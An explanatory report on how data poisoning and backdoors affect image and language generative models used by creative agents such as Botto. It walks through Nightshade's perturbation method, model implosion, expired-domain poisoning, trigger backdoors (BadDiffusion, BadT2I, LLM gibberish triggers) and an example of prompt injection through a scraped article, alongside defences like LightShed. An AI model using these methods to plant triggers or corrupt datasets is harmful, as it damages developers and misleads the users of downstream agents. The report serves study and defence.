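# Data poisoning of generative models used by creative agents: effects on output quality and provenance

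## What is a creative agent, and where can poisoned data enter it?

A creative agent is an AI system that makes and releases works over time under one identity, choosing at least some of its own prompts, references or outputs. Botto, an image-making system that has released work regularly since October 2021, is a well-documented example. Data poisoning is the practice of deliberately placing corrupted data where a model or agent will learn from it or consult it. A creative agent's data can include the pictures and captions used to train its image generator, files its operators download, articles it looks up and its audience's votes. An outsider could use any of these to change the work without breaking into any system. Researchers have run most poisoning experiments on image generators alone, so conclusions about a whole agent are usually inferred from what happens to one of its parts.

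### Agents and tools

An image generator turns a written request, the prompt, into a picture. An illustrator who types the prompt, looks over the results and keeps one is using the generator as a tool, and sees every image before it reaches the public. A creative agent makes some of these choices itself. Klingemann (2022), who conceived one such agent, Botto, wrote that it would become the tool of a single human artist if individual people could alter its prompts or images.

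In practice this is a matter of degree. Botto's documentation describes the project as "a fully autonomous artist", but Klingemann alone maintains the AI code, and a community votes on the images. The community is a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), whose members govern it by voting with crypto tokens. *This artist has made millions of dollars. And it's not even human* (Chung and Holland, 2026) puts its membership at more than 28,000, of whom about 5,000 are active. Botto's share of the decisions has grown. Under *BIP-89*, a governance proposal that members passed in 2025, it selects its own themes, though the community and the core team can still overrule it.

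For poisoning, how much of the output people look at matters more than the label. The illustrator looks at everything, while people see only a tiny fraction of Botto's output.

### Botto's weekly cycle

An algorithm assembles prompts from random words and phrases and appends the theme of the current 13-week period. Open-source text-to-image models then turn the prompts into pictures. The first model, in 2021, was VQGAN+CLIP, followed by several versions of Stable Diffusion and later Kandinsky 2.1 and Flux.1. The team wants the widest possible range of styles, so it does not fine-tune any of the models (train them further on a chosen set of images).

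A taste model, which learns from past votes to predict how the community will vote, picks 350 of the results. The selection covers a range of predicted scores, not only the highest, and includes some images with features that voters have not seen before. The 350 join a voting pool of 1,050. Each week the 349 lowest-scoring images drop out and the winner leaves as a finished work, which makes room for the next 350. The team registers the winner on a blockchain as a one-off token ("mints" it as an NFT) and auctions it. In the thirteenth week of each period, Botto picks the work itself instead, according to its *Project Summary*. The votes on all the images feed back into the taste model and into the prompt generator, which reuses features of prompts whose images did well.

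Language models draft the short text that accompanies each work, and members used to choose among the drafts. In *BIP-76*, the project contributor MannyBotto proposed leaving that choice to Botto too, and the proposal passed in 2025.

Sources disagree on how many images the cycle produces. Klingemann gave a figure of 4,000 a week in 2022. An older version of Botto's documentation gives 20,000 to 30,000 a week as of August 2024, and the current version gives up to 70,000. Chung and Holland report 70,000 a day, which is almost certainly a slip, because Botto's stock of images that nobody has been shown grew from over 4 million in January 2025 to over 7 million in March 2026, or roughly 50,000 a week. At 70,000 a day, it would have grown that much in six weeks. If Botto produces the current maximum of 70,000 images a week, voters see about one in 200.

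The rest of the cycle looks stable. Botto's *Collapse Aesthetics* page lists 5,250 images shown, 195,288 votes and 13 finished works for January to April 2026. The image total matches a starting pool of 1,050 plus twelve additions of 350. Images received about 37 votes each on average, but most voters look at only a small part of the pool. MannyBotto's *BIP-98* (2026) proposed cutting the pool to 512 for this reason, and had 71.9% support about five hours before voting closed in May 2026. The minting schedule may also change, as the town-hall topics on Botto's *Collective Intelligence* page include a case for minting half as often.

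The larger change came in July 2025, when the team added a second way of making images. Botto's *Creative Reasoning* page describes the steps. A session begins with a hypothesis, a written idea that sets the direction. The engine generates an image and scores it on measures such as composition, emotion and "AI slop detection". It compares the image with its nearest neighbours among works the community has already voted on, rewrites the prompt and tries again, typically up to ten times. This yields a few hundred images a week. The team initially gave the new process one sixth of the voting pool and kept the older bulk process running.

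The new process came with a memory, which the team calls the knowledge graph. It is a database of Botto's past works, votes, press coverage and governance records, along with outside writing about art. It also stores session logs, so later sessions can draw on earlier ones. In May 2026, members approved a trial that MannyBotto proposed in *BIP-96*. For one period, Botto names its own weekly choice from the top 20 works and publishes its reasons, while the community's favourite still goes to auction.

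### How the image models work

VQGAN+CLIP adjusted a picture until a separate model scored it as a good match for the prompt. Most of Botto's later image models are diffusion models, which have three main parts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a good example.

The text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers, or vectors, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar vectors. The denoiser is a neural network that starts with a grid of random noise and removes the noise gradually, usually over a few dozen steps, guided by the text vectors. The grid is a compressed version of the image, with 64 by 64 cells and four numbers in each, which makes it 48 times smaller than a 512-by-512 colour image. The image decoder expands the finished grid into pixels.

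The denoiser learns from captioned pictures. Training takes a compressed picture x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here t measures how far the mixing has gone, and as t increases, ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 (almost all picture) to nearly 0 (almost all noise). The denoiser receives x_t, t and the caption's vectors c, and predicts the noise. Training then adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, to shrink the squared error |ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)|², where ε_θ is the prediction. Over many rounds, the denoiser learns which visual patterns go with which words. If enough pictures with "cubism" in their captions show something else, the predictions for "cubism" shift. Poisoning researchers use "concept" to mean a word like this, which names an object or style that a prompt can ask for.

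Researchers usually report the damage with two measures. One is the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP is a separate image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021. It converts the image and the text into vectors of the same kind, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, often multiplied by 100. On that scale, good matches tend to score around 30, so a drop of a few points can be large.

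FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images, normally one generated and one real. A standard image classifier reduces every image to 2,048 numbers. FID then compares the averages μ of the two sets and their covariances Σ, which describe how the numbers vary together:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower means more alike, and the estimate needs thousands of images to be steady.

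Neither CLIP score nor FID measures whether a picture is good. A dull but recognisable dog gets a high CLIP score for "a dog", and a deliberate move away from photographic realism raises FID against a set of photographs just as damage would. This is tolerable when testing an image generator, but it is a real limitation when evaluating an artist whose style is supposed to change.

### The four entry points

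The deepest entry point is the base model, the general image or text generator on which an agent is built. Developers of open image models collect enormous numbers of pictures and captions from the public web, so anyone who publishes images online has some chance of influencing a future model, though they cannot choose which agents will use it. Botto's team trains no image generator of its own, so Botto's exposure at this point depends entirely on other people's datasets. The effect lasts as long as the weights stay in use, because deleting the bad pictures does not change a model already trained on them. Weights can stay in use for years. Botto's reasoning process of July 2025 started out on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022. Botto's reasoning also relies on language models such as Gemini and Claude, and corrupted text in their training data could in principle affect its prompts.

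Downloaded files give attackers a shorter route into an agent. A style file, usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adapts a base model to a style or subject by adding a compact correction to its weights. People share these files freely on public sites, so an attacker who uploads one, or takes over an uploader's account, can reach every agent whose operator loads it. A tampered style file or whole model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input, the trigger, sets off. Removing the style file ends its direct effect unless the operator has permanently merged it into the model.

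Botto is less exposed to bad style files than many agents would be, because its rules exclude models trained narrowly on one medium or one artist's style. Klingemann may add other new models on his own authority. But whole models are also downloaded, and they could also be poisoned. The team says the reasoning engine may eventually search open-source platforms and add new models that pass "licensing and safety checks", but doesn't say what the safety checks test for.

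Retrieved references and memory are open to far more people. Retrieval means looking up stored images or texts and giving them to a model as context for a new work. Botto's *Agents* documentation describes a vector database, in which each entry has a vector that represents its meaning. One agent rewords the query, the database returns the closest matches, and a language model writes its answer from them. An entry therefore has no effect until it is among the closest matches for a query.

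Much of this material comes from outside. Botto's *Theme Research Agent* page describes software that, for each theme, selects and scrapes material from 300 to 400 websites it ranks as authoritative. The proposal that connected Botto's memory to the art engine in 2025 describes a second agent, which monitors more than 45 art websites and about 75 newsletters and had already collected over 15,000 articles. Audience comments also enter the memory. One of the four ways to form a hypothesis is to draw three art trends at random from Botto's internal dataset. A planted newsletter item could therefore become a recorded trend, then a hypothesis, then a prompt. A newsletter editor or a gallery's publicist could try this without access to Botto's code.

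The team presents the knowledge graph as protection against this. According to Botto's account of its memory, a store of verified facts prevents misinformation and "manipulation of Botto's self", since a language model without one could take in anything from the internet. A curated store is a smaller target than the open web, but the protection is only as good as the verification. Inputs arrive automatically, and the same account describes accuracy checks by selected members as still under way. The team started cautiously, connecting only the two research agents' output to the art engine and planning to open up more as it validated more. A bad entry keeps its influence until somebody deletes it. Even then, the logs of sessions that used it stay in memory unless somebody traces and removes them too.

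Audience feedback is the most public of the four. Anyone can join the community, and in March 2026 the 100 tokens that entitle a member to a share of sale proceeds cost less than $6. Botto's training rules limit how far one large holder can skew the result, but they don't address many separate voters acting together. Feedback can also take forms other than votes. At the Art Basel fair in Hong Kong in March 2026, Chung and Holland watched an installation in which Botto used cameras to pick out a passer-by every two or three minutes and changed a picture based on its reading of the person's facial expression. The project intends to use that data to shape later work.

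The effects of a voting campaign outlast the campaign because the taste model has learned from its votes, though later votes should gradually dilute them. Since January 2025, Botto has also fed randomly chosen past images back into its models as starting points for new ones, so an image shaped by corrupted data can influence others after the data is gone.

All of these are openings in a design. They are not evidence that anyone has used them on Botto.

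### What counts as poisoning, and who would do it

Poisoning differs from accidental contamination because it is intentional. A scraper that pairs thousands of pictures with the wrong captions, or a newsletter that gets an artist's biography wrong, may do the same harm as an attacker, and it may be impossible to distinguish the two by measuring the output. The distinction still matters to an operator because an attacker, unlike an accident, can adapt to a fix.

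Prompt injection is a different technique, in which the attacker hides instructions in an input and the model follows them. For example, Botto's research software might collect an article with a line telling any AI reader to mention a certain sneaker in every prompt. If the article instead falsely claimed that sneakers were the year's great subject in painting, it would contain no instruction and would work by being accepted as true. Injection and poisoning overlap when an injected instruction is saved to memory, where it can act again in later sessions, as poisoned data does.

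Drift is a lasting change in an agent's outputs, whatever its cause, measured against a fixed earlier reference. Botto has drifted a great deal. Chung and Holland describe its early pictures as freakish blends of limb-like forms and its later ones as more nuanced, with metaphor and satire. New models and four years of votes are enough to explain this change, which wouldn't normally be called damage. Poisoning is one of several possible causes of drift, but it doesn't always cause drift. If a backdoor's trigger never comes up, the agent's ordinary output looks the same as before.

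Different motives suggest different routes. A saboteur who wants to make the work worse could use any of them. An advertiser who wants a product or brand to appear in the pictures might target the agent's memory, where one well-placed text may be enough. Fraud is another possible motive, since Botto's works have sold for more than $6 million in total. Someone who owns works in one style might organise votes to pull the agent towards that style, hoping to raise the price of those works. Artists may also poison data to protest against developers who scraped their pictures for training without permission. The tool Nightshade was made for this purpose, and it alters images so that they corrupt a model that trains on them. Such a protest targets the developers of base models, so it would affect an agent like Botto only if the agent adopted a model trained on the altered pictures.

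### Two kinds of record

Finding out what went wrong depends on records, and two kinds are easy to confuse. Content provenance is a record of who or what made a work and how it was edited. Data lineage is a record of the data, models and feedback that shaped the system that made the work.

Botto records a fair amount about its finished works. When the team mints a work, the title, description, metadata and the address of the image file go onto a blockchain, so a buyer can check which image the token refers to. These records would not reveal a poisoned caption in the training set of the model that generated the image. Botto has only partial records of lineage. The team publishes which models it adds in each period, the research software logs its steps in the knowledge graph, and the reasoning process keeps its session logs. These could help an investigator trace a strange motif back to a scraped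 article, but they don't cover the base model's training data, which somebody else collected.

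## How can a small amount of poisoned data change what a base model produces?

An image generator learns what a word means mostly from the pictures whose captions contain it, so an attacker can corrupt one word by outweighing those pictures rather than the hundreds of millions of others in the training set. In laboratory tests, about 100 deliberately altered images were enough to make an existing model draw the wrong thing for a common word. The number needed depends heavily on how much clean data the model trains on alongside them. A detector published in 2025 recognises the best-known kind of altered image almost every time.

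### Concept sparsity

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) calls this weakness concept sparsity and measures it in LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million captioned images used to train many open image models. More than 92% of the nouns in its captions each appear with under 0.04% of the images (240,000). Even "dog" appears with only about 0.1%.

Counting only the exact word understates the clean data, because a model also learns about dogs from pictures of puppies. The researchers therefore also counted words close in meaning, as measured by the distance between CLIP's text vectors. More than 92% of concepts still had under 0.2% of the images. Including related words raised some concepts' shares much more than others. "Neon" rose from 0.024% to 0.93%, while "anime" rose only from 0.027% to 0.036% and "fantasy" from 0.040% to 0.047%.

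An agent that works in a narrow style may therefore depend on a small part of its base model's training data, even if the full dataset is enormous. Botto builds its prompts partly from random words, so it probably draws on many such parts.

### How Nightshade alters an image

The simplest attack pairs pictures with the wrong captions. To corrupt what a model produces for "dog", an attacker posts pictures of cats and describes them as dogs in the ALT text, the image description that scrapers collect as a caption. Most visitors would never see this text, although screen readers would read it aloud to blind visitors. A developer who checks whether captions match their images would catch most of these pairs.

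Shan and colleagues' tool, Nightshade, alters the picture but keeps the caption truthful. This works because the denoiser trains on compressed pictures, and two pictures that look quite different to a person can be similar once an encoder has compressed them.

1. The attacker collects real photos of dogs with their captions, finds the 5,000 captions whose text vectors lie closest to "dog", and picks some of them at random. The random choice makes it harder for a defender to rebuild the same set.
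2. The attacker asks a clean image generator for "a photo of cat" many times. The results serve as anchor images.
3. For each dog photo x and anchor image a, the attacker searches for a small change δ that minimises

‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x, x + δ) − p, 0)

F is the encoder, so the first term is the squared distance between the compressed versions of the altered dog and the cat. LPIPS is a standard estimate of how different two images look to a person. The team set p, the limit on this visible difference, at 0.07. The second term is zero below this limit, and above it α sets how steeply the penalty grows. The search can therefore push the dog's features towards the cat's while the photo still looks like the same dog. Each image needed 500 steps of optimisation, which took about a minute and a half on one graphics card.

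Training on the altered photo pairs the word "dog" with cat-like features. Nightshade's samples are also unusually potent because they all push the model's weights in the same direction. Their captions focus on one word, and their anchors are typical pictures of one other thing. Ordinary dog photos vary in pose, background and caption wording, so the changes they make to the weights partly cancel out. The consistency of Nightshade's samples seems to matter a lot. Poison made with Glaze, an earlier tool from the same laboratory that alters images to hide an artist's style, needed 800 samples, about as many as plain mislabelling takes.

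### What it did to four image models

The researchers attacked 121 concepts, 91 of them objects and 30 of them art styles. They used four models. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned images. They trained the other three, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, further on new images from LAION, as developers do when they update an existing model. The paper gives the amount of new clean data as 100,000 images in its main text but 50,000 in its appendix.

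A CLIP-based classifier labeled 1,000 images generated for each attack. An attack succeeded on an image if the classifier assigned it to any concept other than the one in the prompt. With clean models, this happened less than 8% of the time. A panel of 185 people also rated images, and generally gave the attacks higher success rates than the classifier did.

Mislabelled pairs worked but took hundreds of samples. In the model trained from scratch, 500 samples gave a 77% success rate and 1,000 gave 92%. The three existing models took 750 samples to reach 85%. Nightshade reached 70–80% with 50 samples and more than 84% with 200, and its inventors describe about 100 as enough. The attack still succeeded about 90% of the time across more than 300 variations of the prompt, such as "back view of a dog".

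Image quality also declined. Among the pictures that still showed the right subject, participants judged only 40% usable after 25 poisoned samples and 20% after 50. One example in the paper is a dog with six legs.

Nobody ran these tests on a creative agent, and an agent's selection step would probably change the outcome. Botto's taste model and voters choose from a very large number of images, so they could discard most six-legged dogs, but they would be less likely to discard a well-made picture of the wrong thing. If a poisoned model drew cartoons whenever a prompt asked for cubism, the cartoons might be attractive and win votes. Art styles also seem easier to corrupt. In the mislabelling tests, the output went wrong sooner for styles than for objects, probably because a style covers the whole picture while an object occupies part of it.

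The damage spreads to related words. The figures below are for Stable Diffusion XL, and distance means distance between text vectors.

| Distance from the poisoned word | Average number of concepts | Success with 100 samples | Success with 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the word itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Under 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

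The last row is within the error rate of a clean model, so a single attack doesn't affect most words. But it does affect closely related ones, so replacing "dog" with "puppy" in a prompt doesn't avoid the problem. After the team poisoned art styles with 200 samples each, even prompts that named only an artist known for the style, such as "a painting by Picasso" for cubism, went wrong more than 90% of the time.

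Further training on clean data weakens a poisoning attack only slowly. An attack on Stable Diffusion 2 that used 500 poisoned samples still succeeded 84% of the time after the model was trained on 200,000 more clean images.

### How many images would a real attack need?

In the model trained from scratch, each concept had an average of 2,260 clean images related to it. The researchers varied this amount and found that the poison needed for a 90% success rate grew in proportion, at about 2% of the related clean images. For an average concept this gives

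0.02 × 2,260 ≈ 45 images

This roughly agrees with the 70–80% success the team saw at 50 samples. Applying the same ratio to the much larger LAION-Aesthetic gives totals that vary widely by word. These totals are extrapolations, because the team established the ratio only in its small model.

| Concept | Related images in LAION-Aesthetic | 2% of them (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 72,000 | 1,440 |
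| Anime | 216,000 | 4,320 |
| Portrait | 19.7 million | 394,000 |

One determined person could perhaps make 1,440 images and get them scraped, but getting 394,000 into a training set would take an organised campaign or a tool with very many users.

The results on existing models seem to contradict this. Those models had already learned from an average of 986,000 clean images per concept, and 2% of that is nearly 20,000, yet 100 or 200 poisoned images were enough. The effect probably depended mainly on how many clean images of the concept were in the new batch. If 0.1% of captions mention dogs, a batch of 100,000 new images contains about 100 dog images, and 200 poisoned ones outnumber them two to one.

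The figure of 100 images applies to a developer who updates a finished model on a fairly small batch, and much less to one who trains from scratch on a web-scale collection. Hobbyists and small companies often update public models this way. An agent that uses one of these updated models is probably more exposed to poisoning than one that uses the original weights.

### Model implosion

Shan and colleagues also attacked many concepts in Stable Diffusion XL at once, with 100 samples for each. With 250 concepts poisoned, FID rose from 15.0 to 39.6, and the CLIP score fell from 33 to 24 on the 100-point scale. With 500, FID was 47.4 and the CLIP score was 21, close to the values for random noise (49.4 and 20). The model also failed on prompts that the attack had not targeted, such as "a person" and "a painting".

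Attacking 250 concepts with 100 poisoned images each takes 25,000 images, which is no longer a small amount. They make up between a fifth and a third of the training images in the update, depending on which of the paper's two figures for clean data is right.

In *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, later tried to explain the effect by examining cross-attention, the part of the denoiser that links words to regions of the picture. In a normal model, a map of the links for "bird" shows the outline of a bird. After they poisoned only that word, the map showed a chandelier. After they poisoned 500 words with 40 samples each, the maps showed scattered noise, even for unpoisoned words such as "seashell".

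Their explanation is that a model can absorb one false pairing but not hundreds of conflicting ones. To measure the conflict, they give every image x and caption y in the training set an alignment difficulty:

AD(x, y) = α · D(x, y) + (1 − α) · (1/N) · Σₖ |D_img(x, xₖ) − D_txt(y, yₖ)|

D(x, y) is the distance between the image and its caption, as measured by CLIP. The sum compares the pair with all N pairs in the dataset and grows when similar images have different captions or different images have similar captions. The researchers set α to 0.8, so the mismatch between an image and its own caption counts most. Across the dataset, the score rose from 0.44 with no poison to 0.59 with 500 mislabelled concepts. They proved that difficulty increases with the number of poisoned concepts. They conjecture that high difficulty makes a model collapse, and their experiments fit this.

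In those experiments, an image counted as useful if it both matched its prompt and passed an automatic test of visual appeal. The share of useful images from Stable Diffusion XL fell from 88% with clean data to 50% with 100 mislabelled concepts and 38% with 500. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share fell from 89% to 18% with 100 concepts, and many of the images were a single block of colour. Nightshade-style poison, which has truthful captions, had the same effect but took more concepts. A model trained on only ten kinds of object did not collapse, which suggests that the collapse depends on a varied vocabulary.

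Here too, the total number of poisoned samples can be large. Five hundred concepts with 40 samples each make up 40% of the 50,000 training images, though 100 concepts make up only 8%. Training a collapsed model on 30,000 clean images only partly restored it, raising the share of pictures that matched their prompts from 57% to 73%, compared with 90% before the attack. Ding and colleagues recommend going back to a copy saved before the poisoning, which an agent's operator can easily do if they have kept the old weights.

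Most of this evidence comes from one laboratory at the University of Chicago, but some comes from elsewhere. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023), researchers poisoned Stable Diffusion so that harmless prompts produced hateful memes. Five poisoned samples were enough for features of the target meme to appear, and with 20 the images closely resembled it. The attack also damaged the model's other output, which made the poisoning easier to notice. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) treats implosion as an established obstacle and explores ways to plant many hidden behaviours in one model without causing it.

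### Ways into the training data

Buying an expired domain is a more reliable way to poison training data than posting altered images online, because someone who posts images can't know which sites a developer will scrape. Datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses.

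*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) searched LAION-400M for suitable captions whose image domains an attacker could buy for $1,000 in total. It then trained a CLIP model with 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, to make it misclassify particular pictures. This succeeded 60% of the time. A second version of the attack aimed to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe. If that worked on an agent's pictures, it could suppress a harmless work.

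CLIP doesn't generate images, and making it misclassify one chosen picture is a narrower goal than corrupting what a model generates for a word. The experiment does show that a buyer can poison a model using captions other people wrote. Dataset maintainers could protect against this by storing a digital fingerprint of every image, but the check would also reject pictures that a website had only resized.

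Replacing web captions with model-written ones, as many developers now do, did little to stop Nightshade, although it should defeat mislabelled pairs. When Shan and colleagues recaptioned their poisoned images with a captioning model called BLIP, the attack's success rate fell by less than 6%. BLIP usually recognised the dog and wrote "dog", which is the caption the attack depends on.

The captioning model can also be the target. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack that poisons the captioner so that its false captions enter the training data of image generators. An attacker can also fool a captioner that nobody has poisoned. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) altered 7 of the 577 patches into which a captioner divides an image, about 1.2% of the picture, and got the caption he wanted 94–96% of the time. In principle, this would let an attacker attach false captions even when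 the developer has discarded the original ones. But the attack targets only captions, and an image generator trained on them might behave differently.

Poisoned text matters for agents that write their own prompts. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Each poisoned document was a snippet of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and a run of random words. With 250 such documents in the training data, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

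Needing only a fixed number of poisoned examples at every size seems to conflict with Nightshade's 2% rule. The likely reason is that the poison has to outweigh different amounts of clean data. "Dog" has many clean examples, and a bigger dataset adds more. An invented trigger phrase is the extreme case of a sparse concept because it has no clean examples, so a bigger dataset adds nothing to offset the poison.

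Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned a later stage of training, and in a test where the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Further clean training gradually weakened the German backdoor. An agent's operator would soon notice gibberish in the prompts, but a backdoor that subtly added one motif to them would be harder to spot. The researchers tested only gibberish, language switching and obedience to harmful requests.

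### Filters and LightShed

Shan and colleagues tested several defences against Nightshade, their own poisoning attack, using 300 poisoned images for each concept. One filter removed images on which a clean model had an unusually large training error. It caught 47% of the poisoned images and wrongly discarded 10% of the clean ones. With the remaining 159 poisoned images, the attack's success rate fell by less than 5%. A second filter, which compares images with their captions, caught 89% of mislabelled pairs but only 47% of Nightshade's. A third method, which looked for odd patterns in how each image changes the model, caught less than 32% of the poisoned images.

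Watching for a sudden surge in one word doesn't work well either, because word counts vary too much by chance. Between two random samples of 500,000 images from LAION, about a fifth of concepts differed in frequency by more than 30%. Adding 300 poisoned images changed the frequency of most concepts by less than 30%.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) looks for the marks that a particular tool leaves, whereas the earlier filters look for unusual data in general. Anyone can download Nightshade, so the researchers could run it on clean pictures to produce as many poisoned examples as they liked, then train a detector on them. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), LightShed returns a confidence score for an image x, an estimate δ̂ of the alteration, and a cleaned image x − δ̂.

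LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. If it did as well outside the laboratory, only about four of 20,000 poisoned images would get past it, far fewer than any Nightshade experiment needed. This is strong evidence that a developer who makes the effort can neutralise the public version of Nightshade.

LightShed's results are weaker evidence about the underlying technique. The detector learned from examples, and an attacker who writes a private tool doesn't release any. Foerster and colleagues report that one detector can recognise several different tools, which would help, but a new tool designed to evade LightShed is a harder test. Developers also have to choose to run the detector, and a hobbyist who updates a public model may not bother, even if large companies can afford to scan everything.

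### Do the results apply to current models?

The Nightshade and implosion experiments all used image models or designs from 2022 and 2023, and newer models differ in ways that could change the results. Flux.1, for example, which Botto has used, has a different encoder and a different kind of denoiser from the early versions of Stable Diffusion. Many developers also rely more on licensed images, stricter filtering and machine-written captions.

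There is some reason to expect the attack to work on newer models. When Shan and colleagues made the poison with one of their four models and used it against another, attacks with 200 poisoned samples succeeded at least 72% of the time. Concepts are also sparse in training data because of how people write captions, which a new model design doesn't change. But results from four models of the same short period are weak evidence about a 2026 model with a new encoder and a filtered dataset. Such a model might be vulnerable, but the number of poisoned samples needed is unknown.

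No one has publicly confirmed a case of poisoning that harmed a deployed image model. Shan and colleagues counted 250,000 downloads of Nightshade in the five days after its release, and the LightShed project page gives a combined total of over 8.8 million for Glaze and Nightshade. Downloads don't show how many altered images people posted, or whether any developer trained on them. A developer who found damage before release could return to an older version without disclosing it, and if a released model responded badly to one word in prompts, users might mistake that for an ordinary weakness.

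Some models were released too early to have been trained on images made with the public version of Nightshade, which became available in January 2024. The original weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Botto's reasoning process first used, came out in 2022. A later update of those weights by someone else could still have included such images.

### Poisoning as protest

Artists use these tools because they have few other ways to refuse to have their work used for training. A website can ask scrapers to stay away, and some developers keep opt-out lists, but Shan and colleagues point out that compliance is voluntary and that outsiders can't verify it. They present Nightshade as a deterrent, since paying for licensed images looks cheaper if scraped ones might damage a model. They suggest that large rights holders could coordinate. Disney, for instance, could poison its pictures of Cinderella.

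Glaze has the more modest aim of stopping people from copying one artist's style by fine-tuning a model on 10 or 20 of that artist's pictures. It does not alter the base model. *Glaze* (2023) acknowledged that older, unprotected works remain available to copy and that a future method might defeat the protection. It also reported that smoothing the pixels did not remove the alteration Glaze makes to a picture.

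Other researchers are less optimistic. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) tested Glaze at its highest setting, along with two similar tools, and concluded that such tools cannot reliably protect artists. The disagreement is partly about access, because Glaze is closed-source and its developers declined to give the critics a version with adjustable settings. Secrecy may slow attackers down, but it also makes the protection harder to check.

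LightShed weakens a fallback argument for Nightshade. Shan and colleagues had argued that developers who learned to detect poisoned images would discard them, so the artist's work would still stay out of the training data. But LightShed can remove the alteration and leave a usable picture, so a developer could detect a poisoned image, clean it and train on it anyway. In a University of Cambridge statement, Foerster said that artists need to know they "are still at risk", and that the team hopes to help build better tools.

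Another objection is that a poisoned image can harm any model that trains on it, including one whose developer had permission for most of its data, and everyone who later builds on that model. Large companies can pay for filtering more easily than small open projects can, so the protest may do the most harm to developers with the least money. Supporters can reply that anyone who trains only on licensed or volunteered images has little to fear. That is a fair answer for developers, but an artist or agent using the model usually can't check what it was trained on.

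No court appears to have ruled on whether artists may poison their own images. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits knowingly transmitting code or information and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. An artist could argue that she transmitted nothing to the developer, because the developer's scraper took the file from her site. The developer could answer that Nightshade is designed to cause damage, which bears on intent. Someone who bought an expired domain to replace the images paired with other people's captions would find it harder to argue that she was only protecting her own work.

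Copyright law may not help artists much either. It protects particular works, not styles, as the LightShed project page notes. Developers who strip out the alterations might face a claim under the US ban on removing copyright management information, which includes details such as the title, the author's name and the conditions of use. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), the Glaze team's reply to an earlier removal method, cites a commentary on this ban. The claim would be difficult to win, because an invisible distortion contains none of these details.

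## How do hidden triggers and tampered style files alter an agent's work?

A model with a backdoor produces ordinary pictures until its trigger appears, and then produces what an attacker chose. In tests on image generators, tampered style files put a Nike logo into more than 90% of the pictures whose prompts contained the word "sportswear". On other prompts, people liked pictures made with the tampered files about as much as those made with the originals. The tests did not include a whole creative agent. But an agent that writes its own prompts could set off a trigger by accident, and a curator who checks only finished works might take years to notice.

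### How a backdoor differs from general corruption

Nightshade damages the images a model generates for a poisoned word for every user, so if the word is "dog", anyone who asks for a dog can discover the problem. A backdoor has to pass that kind of check. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) describes a user who downloads a public model, measures its image quality with FID and keeps it if the score is as good as the publisher claims. The attacker therefore needs the model to generate normal images except when the trigger is present.

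Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark that compares attacks of this kind, express both aims in one training objective. For a trigger in the prompt, it amounts to minimising

α · |M′(p + trigger) − M(q)|² + γ · |M′(p) − M(p)|²

M is the clean model, M′ is the tampered copy, p is an ordinary prompt, and q is a prompt for what the attacker wants to appear. The α term makes triggered pictures more like what the attacker wants, and the γ term keeps all other pictures the same.

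Planting a backdoor usually requires more access than Nightshade does. In most of the attacks below, the attacker trains or edits the weights directly and then publishes the model or style file. The attack reaches an agent through that downloaded file rather than through scraped images. Chou and colleagues consider this realistic because people already download Stable Diffusion variants retrained by third parties.

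### Backdoors in the text encoder and the denoiser

Rickrolling the Artist, an attack that Struppek and colleagues published in 2023, changes a model's text encoder but not its denoiser. According to *Awakening the Hydra*, the attacker fine-tunes a copy of the encoder until a prompt with the trigger gets nearly the same vectors as the attacker's own prompt, then replaces the original encoder with the copy. The denoiser then produces a competent picture of the wrong subject, often without the other details in the original prompt.

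BadT2I, also from 2023, trains the denoiser to change its noise predictions when the trigger is present. One version pastes a small picture into a corner of the image, another replaces an object, and a third changes the style.

Chou and colleagues' attack, BadDiffusion, also changes the denoiser, but its trigger sits in the starting noise instead of the prompt. For the poisoned examples, BadDiffusion adds a picture r, which contains the trigger, to the usual mix of picture and noise:

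x′_t = √ᾱ_t · z + (1 − √ᾱ_t) · r + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here z is the picture the attacker wants. At small t, x′_t is mostly z, and at large t it is r covered in noise. The denoiser therefore learns to turn noise containing the trigger into z. In the paper's main illustration, the trigger is a pair of glasses and z is a picture of a cat. The model turns noise without the glasses into a variety of faces, but always turns noise with the glasses into the same cat. Chou and colleagues report that poisoning 5% of the training data is enough, and that an attacker can fine-tune a finished model instead of training a new one.

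An agent that starts every picture from fresh random noise would practically never encounter this trigger, but one that starts from existing images, as Botto sometimes does, might. This is only a possibility, because BadDiffusion's tests used small models that take no text prompt.

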